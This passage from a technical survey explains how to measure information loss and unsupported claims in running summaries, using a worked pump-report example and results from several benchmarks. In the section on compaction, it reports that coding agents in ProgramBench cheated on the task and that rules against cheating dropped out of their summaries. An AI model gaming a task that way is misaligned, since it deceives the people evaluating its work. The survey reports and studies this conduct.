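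Adding summaries to the input does not always help. In *Parthenon Law* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini did worse on legal tasks as the documents grew longer, and giving it a stored summary of each document barely changed that decline. The largest drops were in tasks such as extracting and comparing individual facts, where the model used the summaries instead of the originals.

Reading in chunks recovered much of what the single pass missed in the court cases. Dou and colleagues had smaller open models read the documents 16,000 tokens at a time and add new values to a running checklist. Recall was 28.2 points higher than the average for the five best models' single-pass summaries, and 36.6 points higher for settlements. But the checklist had no tight length limit, and the models went through the documents separately for each of the 26 items. The gain therefore shows that models can find these facts when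 they read in chunks, but not whether a running summary would keep them as space runs out.

Wrong values also persisted in the checklists from chunk to chunk, and the models filled in items that the experts had left empty. The best chunk-by-chunk result scored 38.8 overall, against 46.9 when GPT-4.1 extracted the same items from the complete documents. GPT-4.1 is a different and larger model, so the reading method may explain only part of that gap.

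## Measuring what a summary has lost

A summary's recall depends on which facts an evaluator chooses and what counts as keeping a fact, so loss rates from different studies are hard to compare.

The quickest measure, a similarity score between two texts, barely changes when details are missing. In *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression*, Zou, Tong and Li (2026) deleted most of the text of BBC news articles by rule and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rebuild the articles from what remained. They then computed BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words of two texts by meaning. With 10 percent of the characters left, the rebuilt articles scored 0.85 out of 1 but contained only 27 percent of the names and other entities in the originals. Under another deletion rule, only 2 percent of the entities survived, but the score was still 0.81. Zou and colleagues note that fluent text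 in the right genre scores above 0.8 whatever it asserts. They tested rebuilt articles rather than summaries, but the weakness is in the score, so it would affect summaries too.

### Matching numbers, names and codes

A program can instead search the summary for exact details. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, do this for summaries of a model's reasoning about maths problems and puzzles. Fixed rules extract a set of items, such as numerical facts and coordinates, from the source H and from the summary S. If I(X) is the set of items in text X, then:

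Recall(S, H) = |I(H) ∩ I(S)| / |I(H)|

Bad(S, H) = |I_bad(S; H)| / |I(S)|

Vertical bars denote the number of items in a set, and ∩ denotes the items that two sets share. I_bad is the set of items in the summary that are absent from the source or conflict with a value in it.

For the pump report, suppose the rules extract model numbers, full dates and all other figures written in digits. The report contains ten such items: HX-4520B, HX-4250B, 3 March, 38.5, 41.2, 212, 1,400, 47, 3,150 and 500. Only 1,400 and 3,150 appear in the final summary, so recall is 20 percent. The summary also contains 200, which is not in the report, so one of its three items counts as bad, even though "about 200 hours" is a fair rounding of 212. The invented claim about safety standards doesn't count as bad because it contains no digits.

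The bad-item rate needs to be read alongside recall, because a model can avoid bad items by writing very little. When Cao and Xie limited an untrained summariser to 128 tokens instead of 512, the bad-item rate fell by more than half in all five of their settings, but recall also fell, from a range of 22–53 percent to 9–35 percent.

Exact matching takes little compute and gives the same result every time. Its main weakness is that it ignores how details are connected, as with the £50,000 in the lorry story. It also misses details written in a different format, unless the program standardises them first. In AgingBench, Zhu and colleagues ignore capital letters, punctuation and the separators in long numbers, so "1,400" matches "1400", but "fourteen hundred" would still count as missing.

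### Checking atomic claims

A more flexible method has a language model judge whether the summary entails each atomic claim taken from the source, as Jeong and colleagues did to measure how much of each chunk entered a running summary. A judge can recognise paraphrases and detect figures attached to the wrong thing, but results vary between judges. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, checked whether 269 instructions that users had given coding agents in 44 real sessions survived the next compaction. The summaries had dropped 19 percent of the instructions according to one judge and 24.5 percent according to a judge from a different model family.

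The wording of the claims can matter even more. Evaluators often make each claim self-contained, so that a judge can understand it without the others. One such claim from the pump report would be "The HX-4520B ran 1,400 hours without a leak." The final summary doesn't entail this claim because it leaves out the model number. If every claim about a pump includes its model number, the summary entails none of the claims in the report, even though it gets the running time and price right.

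A high count of surviving claims also doesn't guarantee a useful summary. Jeong and colleagues trained one version of their summariser with the score on the multiple-choice questions as a reward, and another without it. On scientific papers, the version trained without that reward had more supported claims in its final summaries, averaging 63.4 against 54.0, but scored lower on the questions, at 50.3 percent against 66.4 percent.

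### Scoring the pump summary

The pump report can be split into twelve facts. The table below uses a lenient scoring rule, under which a fact about a pump can count as kept even if the pump's name is lost. The names are counted as separate facts.

| Fact in the report | Chunk | Final summary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested pump is the HX-4520B | 1 | "HX-series" | Lost |
| Its rated flow is 38.5 litres a minute | 1 | Missing | Lost |
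| The test began on 3 March | 1 | "from March" | Blurred |
| The comparison pump is the HX-4250B | 2 | "HX-series" | Lost |
| Its flow is 41.2 litres a minute | 2 | Missing | Lost |
| It leaked after 212 hours | 2 | "about 200 hours" | Blurred |
| The tested pump ran 1,400 hours without a leak | 3 | "1,400 hours" | Kept |
| The temperature reached 47 °C | 3 | "extreme heat" | Blurred |
| Technicians replaced the filter twice | 3 | Missing | Lost |
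| The report recommends the pump that did not leak | 4 | "recommends it" | Kept |
| It costs €3,150 per unit | 4 | "€3,150 per unit" | Kept |
| The operator must change the filter every 500 hours | 4 | Missing | Lost |

The summary keeps three facts exactly, blurs three and loses six. Strict recall is 3/12, or 25 percent. If blurred facts count as kept, recall is 50 percent.

An evaluator can also give each fact i a weight wᵢ for its importance and a mark kᵢ, which is 1 for a kept fact, 0 for a lost one and a value in between for a blurred one. Weighted recall is then Σwᵢkᵢ / Σwᵢ. Suppose a buyer cares most about the recommended pump's model number, the recommendation, the price and the filter condition. These four facts get a weight of 3 and the other eight a weight of 1. An engineer comparing the pumps might instead give a weight of 3 to both model numbers, both flow rates and both running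 times.

| Weights | Blurred facts count as lost | Blurred facts count half | Blurred facts count as kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 25.0% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Buyer | 35.0% | 42.5% | 50.0% |
| Engineer | 20.8% | 31.3% | 41.7% |

The same summary scores anywhere from 21 to 50 percent. Evaluators can avoid choosing a flattering score by fixing the facts and weights before they read any summaries, and by reporting blurred facts separately. How much blurring matters depends on how the summary is used. "About 200 hours" is enough to show that one pump failed early, but someone placing an order can't use a blurred part number.

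### Asking questions about the summary

A probe question tests whether a reader can use what the summary contains. The multiple-choice test by Jeong and colleagues has four options per question and gives 1 point for a right answer, −1/3 for a wrong one and 0 for "insufficient information".

The penalty makes blind guessing worthless on average. A random choice among four options is right with probability 1/4 and wrong with probability 3/4, so the expected score is:

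(1/4 × 1) + (3/4 × −1/3) = 1/4 − 1/4 = 0

With m options, the penalty that has this effect is 1/(m − 1). Informed guesses still gain points on average. With four options, guessing gains an average of 1/9 of a point if the reader can rule out one option, and 1/3 if it can rule out two. If the reader's best answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is (4p − 1)/3 points, so answering helps whenever p is above 25 percent. An evaluator who considers wrong answers more harmful can raise the penalty. If a wrong answer loses a full point, answering helps only when p is above 50 percent.

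Even if random guessing scores zero on average, it can score well above or below zero on a short test. With five questions, the standard deviation from guessing is about 26 percentage points, so the score is far too noisy to judge a single summary. Over the full test of 1,690 questions on 338 papers, the standard deviation is only about 1.4 points.

Two controls make the results easier to interpret. Asking the questions without any summary shows how many the model can answer from general knowledge or from clues in the questions' wording. Asking them with the full document shows how many it can answer when nothing is missing. The score also depends on how readily the model abstains. Zhu and colleagues ask for only a bare value, which they say discourages abstention and probably makes their accuracy figures too high.

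The choice of questions affects the score in the same way as the weights in the pump example. If the questions covered only whether either pump leaked, what the recommended one costs and how long it ran, the pump summary would look almost perfect.

### Finding the update that lost a fact

A low score on the final summary doesn't show where the loss happened. To find out, an evaluator can save every version and check the same facts in each one. In the pump example, S₁ keeps all three facts read so far and S₂ all six. The draft at update 3 keeps all nine, but only one survives the compress call exactly. Five of the six lost facts disappeared in that call. The sixth, the filter condition, never entered the summary. A stricter update prompt could have helped with the filter condition but not with the other five, because the compress call used a different prompt.

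Checking every version of a book summary with a language model would be expensive and is seldom necessary. If a fact is present in S₁ and missing from S₉₃, the evaluator can check the version halfway between them, keep the half in which the fact disappears, and repeat. The search finds an update that lost the fact in at most seven checks. If a later chunk restated the fact, the model may have lost it more than once, and the search finds only one loss.

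Zhu and colleagues checked the same facts at ten points between sessions 8 and 50, so they could usually narrow a loss to about five updates. Salle and colleagues checked every compaction summary in ProgramBench, a test in which an agent must rebuild an existing program from scratch. The task had three rules against cheating: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, summaries were missing 0.92 of the three rules after the first compaction, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth.

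The rise is consistent with lost rules not coming back. But the later averages include only the runs that lasted that long, and the models differ greatly. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries lacked 2.73 rules on average, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. If the models that lose more rules also compacted more often, the average would rise even if each run lost all its missing rules at the first compaction. Tracking the same runs throughout would distinguish between the two explanations.

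### Missing from the summary or missed by the reader

A model can also give a wrong answer when the summary contains the right one. To tell these cases apart, Zhu and colleagues replace parts of an AI agent's memory system with perfect versions and ask the same questions under three conditions:

1. The agent uses its own stored notes and its own search.
2. The notes stay the same, but a perfect search finds every note that contains the right answer or a competing one.
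3. The agent receives the original passages that state the right answer and its competitors.

Let A₁ be the share of questions the model answers correctly using the notes its search finds, A₂ the share when it is given the right notes, and A₃ the share when it is given the original passages. The write error, A₃ − A₂, is the accuracy lost because the notes lack something the passages contain. The read error, A₂ − A₁, is the accuracy lost because the search doesn't find the right notes. The utilisation error, 1 − A₃, is the share of questions the model gets wrong even with the original passages. The three add up to the total error, 1 − A₁.

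A running summary is short enough to go into the prompt whole, so there is no search step to replace. Zhu and colleagues therefore skip the second condition and have a program check whether the summary contains the right value. They count a write error if the value is absent and a read error if it is present but the model missed it. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly from the original passages but only 60 from the summary. If the summary lacks the right value in 25 of the 35 extra failures, the write error is 25 points and the read error is 10. The other 5 points, lost even with the original passages, are utilisation error.

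Better updates can reduce write errors, while fixing read errors requires a better reader or a clearer summary. When Zhu and colleagues turned their questions into tasks, memories kept in the prompt often still contained the value, but the model overlooked it while working.

However, the method can count a fault in the summary as a read error. The final pump summary doesn't say which pump ran for 1,400 hours, so a reader can't tell how long the HX-4520B ran. The program would still count a read error, because the figure 1,400 is in the summary. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat their results as pointing to the likely stage of an error, not its exact cause. The method also uses one category, write error, for both facts that never entered the summary and facts that a later update deleted.

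### Whether lost facts matter in use

Recall is worth measuring only if it helps to predict how well people or programs perform using the summary. Cao and Xie's reasoning summaries provide some evidence that it does. On Futoshiki, a number puzzle similar to sudoku, training the summariser raised recall from 33 to 57 percent, and the share of puzzles solved rose from 34 to 46 percent. On maths problems, recall rose only from 22 to 27 percent, and accuracy from 45.0 to 46.5 percent. Training also reduced bad items, so higher recall may not explain all of the improvement.

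The advantage on maths disappeared when the model could write four times as many tokens. Cao and Xie suggest that the model then had room to recalculate what the poorer summaries had omitted. With extra time, a reader may be able to recalculate a lost intermediate result, but not a lost part number.

The largest direct test of this kind concerns AI agents. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts: 79 web searches for obscure information, 96 software tasks and 25 office tasks. They interrupted a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through and had one of 12 models cut the history to about 10 percent of its length. The agent then continued from the same point with the original instructions and the shortened history. It could take only as many further actions as the successful run had needed.

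After compaction, the agent finished between 46.0 and 68.5 percent of the tasks, depending on which model had shortened the history, with an average of 56.7 percent. It finished the most tasks when Claude Opus 5 had shortened the history. The timing of the compaction had opposite effects on searches and software tasks.

| Point of compaction | Searches, with shortened history | Software, with shortened history | Software, with no history |
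|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

The last column gives results for when the agent received no account of its earlier work but could still see its changes to the code. A quarter of the way through, it did about as well without the summary as with it. By the later stages, the code recorded much of the progress, and the summary added about 14 percentage points. A search leaves no such record, so the summary had to hold more evidence as the search went on.

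In the failed runs, Chen and colleagues found that agents repeated finished work more often, by 18.2 percentage points, if the summary had omitted something critical. Repeated work uses up the limited number of actions, so an omission can cause failure even if the agent could eventually find the information again. Part of the drop may come from the action limit itself, since even agents that continued from their full history would sometimes need more actions than the original run. The main results don't include a comparison with such agents under the same limit.

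Salle and colleagues found much less harm. They gave agents research and programming tasks lasting up to six or ten hours and varied how full the context could get before compaction, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed across the settings, but GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 at the lowest setting. The study covers few tasks, with two runs of each per setting, so it could have missed a small effect. Its scores include only runs that produced a valid submission, which could hide any tendency for compaction to make runs fail completely.

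The two results are compatible because the studies put different demands on the summary. Chen and colleagues allowed agents only 10 percent of the history and a fixed number of actions, and many of their tasks depended on evidence found only in that history. In the study by Salle and colleagues, the agents had hours to work and could reread their own files to see what they had done. The files did not contain the rules against cheating, but an agent could lose most of those rules and score just as well, because the scores depended only on whether the program worked.

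Losing the rules may not have made the agents cheat. Salle and colleagues found that the cheating began before the first compaction, so the loss cannot explain why it started. In their real coding sessions, though, compaction dropped only 6 percent of the instructions about what to build, compared with about 36 percent of those about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone.

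Someone who has only a document's summary is in the same position as the search agents. In the pump example, testing only whether the buyer chose the right pump would not reveal that the summary had lost the filter condition, because the buyer could choose correctly and then never change the filter.

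## Detecting statements the document does not support

To find unsupported statements, an evaluator takes a statement from the summary and looks for evidence in the document. This reverses the procedure for measuring recall, which checks whether a fact from the document appears in the summary. Metrics that don't use the document, such as BooookScore, can't detect unsupported statements.

### Checking each claim

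The standard check has four steps:

1. Split the summary into self-contained atomic claims.
2. Find the passages in the document that bear on each claim.
3. Judge whether those passages support the claim, contradict it or do neither.
4. Divide the number of supported claims by the total to get the precision.

The judge can be a person or a language model. For the final pump summary, the check gives these results:

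| Claim in the final summary | Evidence in the report | Chunks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two HX-series pumps were in the test | HX-4520B and HX-4250B | 1 and 2 | Supported |
| The test began in March | 3 March | 1 | Supported |
| One pump leaked after about 200 hours | 212 hours | 2 | Supported |
| One pump ran 1,400 hours without a leak | 1,400 hours | 3 | Supported |
| The pump that did not leak ran in extreme heat | 47 °C | 3 | Supported |
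| The pump that did not leak meets safety standards | None | None | Neither |
| The report recommends the pump that did not leak | The HX-4520B had no leak; the report recommends it | 3 and 4 | Supported |
| The recommended pump costs €3,150 | €3,150 per unit | 4 | Supported |

Seven of the eight claims have support, so precision is 87.5 percent. The judge labels the safety claim "neither" because no chunk mentions safety standards. To reach this verdict, the judge has to search the whole document, whereas a single passage can be enough to show a contradiction.

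Precision, like recall, depends on how strict the judge is. A strict judge could reject "extreme heat" as a description of 47 °C, and the recommendation because it omits the report's condition. Rejecting both would make precision 5/8, or 62.5 percent.

### Step checks and source checks

The evaluator of a running summary has to decide what counts as evidence for each claim in the current summary Sₜ. A *step check* uses the previous summary Sₜ₋₁ together with the new chunk cₜ, while a *source check* uses the original chunks c₁ to cₜ.

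| Claim | Step check, update 3 | Source check, update 3 | Step check, update 4 | Source check, update 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pump that did not leak meets safety standards | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| The report recommends the pump that did not leak | Not yet in the summary | Not yet in the summary | Fails | Passes |

At update 3, both checks reject the safety claim because neither S₂ nor chunk 3 mentions safety standards. At update 4, the step check accepts S₃ as evidence, and S₃ includes the claim, so the claim passes. It will pass every later step check as long as it stays in the summary.

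A step check can also reject a true claim. The recommendation fails the step check at update 4 because S₃ had lost the model numbers, but it passes the source check because chunk 3 contains the missing link. Both checks give S₄ a precision of 7/8, but they reject different claims.

A step check at every update would have caught the safety claim at update 3 if the judge had compared S₃ with S₂ and chunk 3. Comparing S₃ with the 48-word draft would have missed the claim, because the draft already contained it.

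The grounding reward that Jeong and colleagues used in training works as an automatic step check. Let w₁ to w_N be the tokens of the new summary, and q the probability that a separate model gives to each token. The score is:

(1/N) Σᵢ [log q(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁, Sₜ₋₁, cₜ) − log q(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)]

A supported statement becomes more probable once the model has the previous summary and the new chunk, while an invented one usually does not. Jeong and colleagues use this difference to score statements. They rejected the reverse test, which measures how well the summary predicts its inputs, because adding a false sentence to a true summary may not lower the result. Like any check of a single step, their score can miss an unsupported claim carried over from the previous summary, because once S₃ contains the safety claim, the same words in S₄ become highly probable.

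Judging single steps can rank summarisers differently from checking their final summaries against the source. In the same study, GPT-4.1 rated, from 1 to 10, how well each update preserved the previous summary while adding the new chunk. On scientific papers, the summariser trained by imitation scored 7.12 and the one with ordinary prompting 6.16. But in the source check of the final summaries, the imitation-trained summariser had the lower precision, at 75 percent compared with 98 percent. The rating also rewards keeping and adding content, so it is not purely a check of each step.

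Step checks use far fewer tokens than source checks run after every update. For a book of 93 chunks of 2,048 tokens, with 900-token summaries, a step check processes fewer than 4,000 tokens per update, or about 350,000 in total. A source check after every update would process about 9 million, because it goes through all the earlier chunks each time. A single source check of the final summary needs only about 190,000 tokens if the judge can assess all the claims in one call, but it can't show which update introduced an error.

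### When the document is too long for the checker

Many checkers can't process a whole book at once. An evaluator can instead retrieve the passages most relevant to each claim and check the claim against those, or check it against every piece of the book and combine the results.

Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, compared ways of combining them. They assembled LongFormFact, a collection of eight datasets containing 1,020 summaries that people had judged for faithfulness to their sources. The sources are news, meetings, government reports, scientific papers and short stories. Their average length ranges from about 770 to 7,600 words across the datasets, much shorter than a book.

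Let M(dᵢ, sⱼ) be 1 if the checker finds that piece dᵢ supports summary sentence sⱼ, and 0 otherwise. For a summary of m sentences, the best method was to take the highest score over the pieces and then average over the sentences:

F = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ M(dᵢ, sⱼ)

The pump's price shows why taking the maximum score makes sense. Only chunk 4 gives the price, so the four chunks score 0, 0, 0 and 1. The maximum, 1, correctly marks the price as supported. Using the average, 0.25, or the minimum, 0, would penalise the summary for a fact that the report states only once.

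The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on faithful summaries and on unfaithful ones. Guessing scores 50.

| Checker | Whole document | Minimum over pieces | Average over pieces | Maximum over pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.1 | 57.8 | 59.9 | 63.3 |
| MiniCheck, a small specialised model | Not tested | 56.5 | 58.1 | 63.3 |

Even the best result is not far above guessing. The evidence for using the maximum instead of the average also comes from only five of the eight datasets, because the other three were not split into pieces and the choice made no difference there. About three quarters of MiniCheck's gain from using the maximum came from one dataset, with 40 summaries of medical papers.

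Where the text is split also affects the score. MiniCheck scored 59.6 with pieces of fixed length and 63.3 with pieces that followed document or section boundaries.

GPT-4o did slightly better with the whole document, but its accuracy depended on the order of the material. Rearranging the articles in a set of news stories changed its score by up to 7.8 points. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend checking each piece separately, which removes the effect of order and lowers accuracy only slightly.

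When a detector checks a statement against each piece of a document and keeps the highest score, that score must be the probability of support. *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (2025), a dataset for detecting hallucinations about scientific papers, instead uses the highest probability of hallucination over all pieces. The paper expects this to bias detectors towards flagging statements. A true statement will look unsupported in most parts of a paper, and one such part is enough to get it flagged.

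Taking the highest support score also rejects a true claim whose evidence is spread over two chunks. In the pump report, no single chunk establishes that two HX-series pumps were in the test, or that the recommended pump is the one that did not leak. Rejecting these two claims would lower precision from 7/8 to 5/8.

A checker that accepts a claim if any one piece supports it can accept a claim that a later piece overturns. In *The Housemaid's Secret*, it would accept that the heroine shot Douglas, because an early chapter supports this, even though a later twist shows otherwise. Every extra piece also adds another chance of finding support by mistake. If the checker wrongly accepts a false claim 1 percent of the time, independently for each piece, the claim has a 61 percent chance of being accepted at least once in 93 pieces.

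Cao, Raman and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*, give an idea of how often summaries combine evidence. They matched the wording of sentences in summaries of companies' annual reports to sentences in the originals. Depending on the model, 9 to 15 percent of the summary sentences combined two sentences from the report. Some of those pairs would fall within a single chunk. But another 44 to 59 percent were too heavily reworded to trace this way, and some of these condensed figures from several places.

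### False claims in book summaries

In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people to check summaries of entire books claim by claim. These people had already read recent novels for pleasure, so nobody had to be paid to read one. Five models summarised 26 books from 2023 and 2024 by hierarchical merging. GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims, and the readers judged each one as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify.

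| Model | Chunk size in tokens | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% |

Claude 3 Opus did best and had the largest chunks, but chunk size can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 Turbo used chunks about fifty times as large as GPT-4's and did no better.

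Most of the false claims concerned events or the state of a character or relationship. Half of them required indirect reasoning to refute. For example, one false claim was that a character's father was pressuring him to join the family business, when the father bribes people to get him his dream job. Searching for a matching sentence is unlikely to show whether such a claim is true.

Kim and colleagues then tested models as judges on 723 claims, 69 of them false, from seven of the books. The scores below are F1 for identifying false claims.

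| Judge | Evidence | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | None | 16.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Five passages found by keyword search | 24.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Passages quoted by the human readers | 25.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Whole book | 38.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Whole book | 58.2 |

The judge did poorly even with the passages that human readers had chosen, so better retrieval would not have solved the problem. Short quotations often lack the context a judge needs. Claude 3 Opus did best with the whole book, but Kim and colleagues still considered it too unreliable to use.

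Later benchmarks address parts of the same problem. StorySumm (2024) covers summaries of short stories, while NoCha (2024) and CLIPPER (2025) test claims about books but do not focus on summaries. LongNovel (2026) covers summaries of Chinese novels and English book chapters, with source lengths varied from 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Half of its 600 test summaries contain hallucinations, including some that models made on their own and others that a model inserted on purpose.

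The benchmark has eight types of error: wrong entities, wrong numbers, wrong relationships, wrong events, wrong causes, events in the wrong order, statements turned into their opposites, and invented events. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

| Detector | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 78.5 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 74.0 |
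| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.0 | 57.5 | 59.7 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on similar examples | 77.5 | 79.5 | 75.0 | 72.0 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 50.0 | 39.2 | 42.0 | 31.0 |

LongNovel concludes that detection gets worse with length. That holds for several models but not for the best one, and the margins of error are wide at the greatest length, which has only 100 summaries. For GPT-5.2-chat at 100,000 tokens, the 95 percent interval runs from 65 to 82. MiniCheck, which had matched GPT-4o on LongFormFact when both took the maximum over pieces, was useless here. The benchmark did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

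Detectors were much better at finding some types of error than others. GPT-5.2-chat identified 83 percent of the wrong numbers but only 36 percent of the events in the wrong order. These figures count an error as identified only if the model's explanation pointed to it. A detector can classify a summary correctly after finding just one of several errors, so someone who corrects only what it reports will leave the others in place.

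### Checking numbers

A program can search a document for the numbers in a summary, but Cao and colleagues showed that finding a number does not establish that the summary uses it correctly. The annual reports they studied averaged about 17,000 words and 480 numbers. For each number in a summary, a program collected every sentence in the report that contained the same value, in any format. The lead author then looked for a sentence that used the number in the same way, and searched the rest of the report if none did. The author checked summaries of 20 reports for each model and found four kinds of error.

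| Error | Example | Claude 2.0 | Claude 2.1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong context | A profit of 75 million becomes a debt of 75 million | 2.4% | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Wrong arithmetic | Loans of $300 million and $250 million add up to $600 million | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Wrong rounding | A figure rounds to the wrong value | 0.4% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Invented number | A net income figure has no source in the report | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0% |

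The percentages are shares of all the numbers checked. They rest on very few cases, since 0.4 percent corresponds to a single number. Cao and colleagues report a total error rate of 4 to 6.5 percent. For two of the models, the total is slightly higher than the sum of the four error types.

Checking whether each number in a summary appears in the report would miss the most common error, which is using a number from the report in the wrong context. It would also raise many false alarms. About a quarter of the numbers in Claude 2.0's summaries were not in the report, but 86 percent of those came from simple operations such as rounding or subtraction.

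A better check compares what the number measures, its unit and its date with the document. If the number isn't in the document, the checker tests whether rounding or a calculation could have produced it. A value rounded to the nearest u should differ from the original by at most u/2. In the pump summary, "about 200 hours" passes as a rounding of 212 to the nearest hundred, because the difference is 12 and the limit is 50.

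In 2024, Cao and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not reliably detect statements the document does not support. LongNovel suggests that newer models are better at it, although a wrong number in a novel is probably easier to spot than a misattributed figure among hundreds in a financial report.

Models still make these errors. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), an annotator scored 51 pairs of model outputs summarising clinical trials on a scale from 1 to 3, where 3 means fully faithful. Factual accuracy averaged 2.29, and numerical results were often imprecise or wrong. The outputs scored worse on unsupported claims, averaging 1.55. These scores can't be compared with the error rates for the financial reports because there was only one annotator and no count of wrong numbers.

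### How one score hides a false sentence

The pump summary has a precision of 87.5 percent, but its seven true claims don't help a buyer who relies on the false one about safety. In a longer summary, one false claim lowers precision less. The prompted summaries of scientific papers by Jeong and colleagues had about 34 claims each and a precision of 98 percent. If errors were independent, about half of those summaries would contain at least one unsupported claim. In FABLES, only five summaries had no claim that a reader marked as less than faithful.

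A checker that gives a whole summary one score is especially likely to miss a single error. Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, tested a small classifier called HHEM. It caught 67.2 percent of hallucinated short answers but only 32.2 percent of summaries with hallucinations, apparently because the true sentences kept the overall score high. They then split each summary into segments and rejected it if any segment scored low. One version of this method caught 54.4 percent of summaries with hallucinations, but it also wrongly rejected 31 percent of sound summaries, up from 20.6 percent.

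When a summary passes only if every segment passes, false alarms add up. A judge that wrongly rejects 5 percent of true segments, independently of one another, will reject 64 percent of flawless summaries with 20 segments. The same problem appeared in LongNovel, where one method checked summaries in pieces of about 75 characters. At 64,000 tokens, this method lowered DeepSeek-v3's balanced accuracy from 68 to 51 percent. GPT-5.2-chat, which makes fewer mistakes on each piece, improved slightly, from 81 to 83 percent.

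People, too, seem to judge a summary by its general impression. Benchmarks usually define a summary as faithful only if every sentence is, but they often have only one human label for the whole text. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether annotators follow this strict definition in *Averaging Bias*. They had five open models judge each sentence in four benchmarks, then combined the scores using either the minimum, which is 0 if any sentence is false, or the mean, which gives partial credit. A summary with one false sentence out of three has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67.

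The human labels correlated better with the mean than with the minimum for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five models on the other two. Judges' mistakes could also produce this pattern, because they affect a minimum more than a mean. The researchers compared the judges with human labels for 492 sentences and calculated that the judges' error rates were too low to explain it.

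Depending on the benchmark, 2 to 40 percent of the summaries that people had labelled faithful contained at least one sentence that all five models flagged as unfaithful. A manual review of 78 such sentences confirmed that 61 were unfaithful.

This bias complicates the LongFormFact results. Wan and colleagues found that averaging over sentences agreed best with human judgements, but this may be partly because the people who labelled whole summaries were averaging too. Three of the eight datasets have only whole-summary labels. A list of the unsupported claims is more useful than an average to someone who needs to trust every statement.

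### Human and model judges

Human checking is slow even without counting the time needed to read the source. Kim and colleagues paid readers who already knew the books $200 per book to check five summaries, which took about 11 hours on average. The total was $5,200, or $40 per summary. For the legal summaries in *Gavel*, which averaged 1,130 words, Dou and colleagues report about an hour of annotation for each long summary. That hour covered only recording which checklist items the summary contained, not comparing them with the court documents.

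Model judges can be very cheap if they read only selected passages. Min and Chen used a judge called Jev to check agents' summaries. In one request, Jev receives all the entries of a new summary, the previous summary, and passages retrieved from the history. No request exceeded 29,000 tokens, and the checks cost between $1.19 and $1.52 per 1,000 tasks. However, Jev checks each summary update rather than comparing the summary with the full source.

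The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same entry. Min and Chen repeated 40 requests, covering 1,598 entries, five times. Verdicts changed on 2.1 percent of the entries with Jev and on 8.6 percent with GPT-5.6 Luna, which was judging summaries it had written itself. Using several judges may help only with shorter texts. In LongNovel, the better of two majority votes, each among three models, reached a balanced accuracy of 82 percent at 16,000 tokens, against 78.5 percent for the best single model. At 64,000 and 100,000 tokens, the better vote had no advantage.

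How much human annotators agree about hallucinations depends on the task. Two annotators who checked 204 LongNovel summaries agreed on whether a summary contained hallucinations with a score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. But they saw each false summary next to a sound version, which makes an error much easier to find, and someone checking a real summary has no sound version to compare it with.

A judge's errors also distort the precision it reports. Suppose that it accepts a share a of the supported claims and rejects a share b of the unsupported ones. If the true precision is p, the judge will report:

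q = pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)

Solving for p gives:

p = (q + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

Suppose the document supports 980 of 1,000 claims, and a judge accepts 95 percent of supported claims and rejects 80 percent of unsupported ones. The judge rejects 16 of the 20 unsupported claims, but also 49 supported ones. The measured precision is therefore 93.5 percent instead of 98 percent, and three quarters of the judge's warnings are false alarms. An evaluator can calculate the true precision from the measured one, but only if they know the judge's acceptance and rejection rates for similar documents.

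Estimating b requires claims that people have confirmed to be unsupported, and good summaries contain few of them. At a true precision of 98 percent, annotators have to check about 1,000 claims to find 20 unsupported ones. With only 20 cases, an observed b of 80 percent is compatible with a true value from about 58 to 92 percent.

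## Methods that reduce loss and invention

A detector that flags false sentences can't restore a lost part number, and any error it misses goes into the next update. Several methods therefore change the update step. Most of the evidence for them comes from conversations, AI agents or question answering, and only two of the methods below have results on long documents.

### Notes that the model never rewrites

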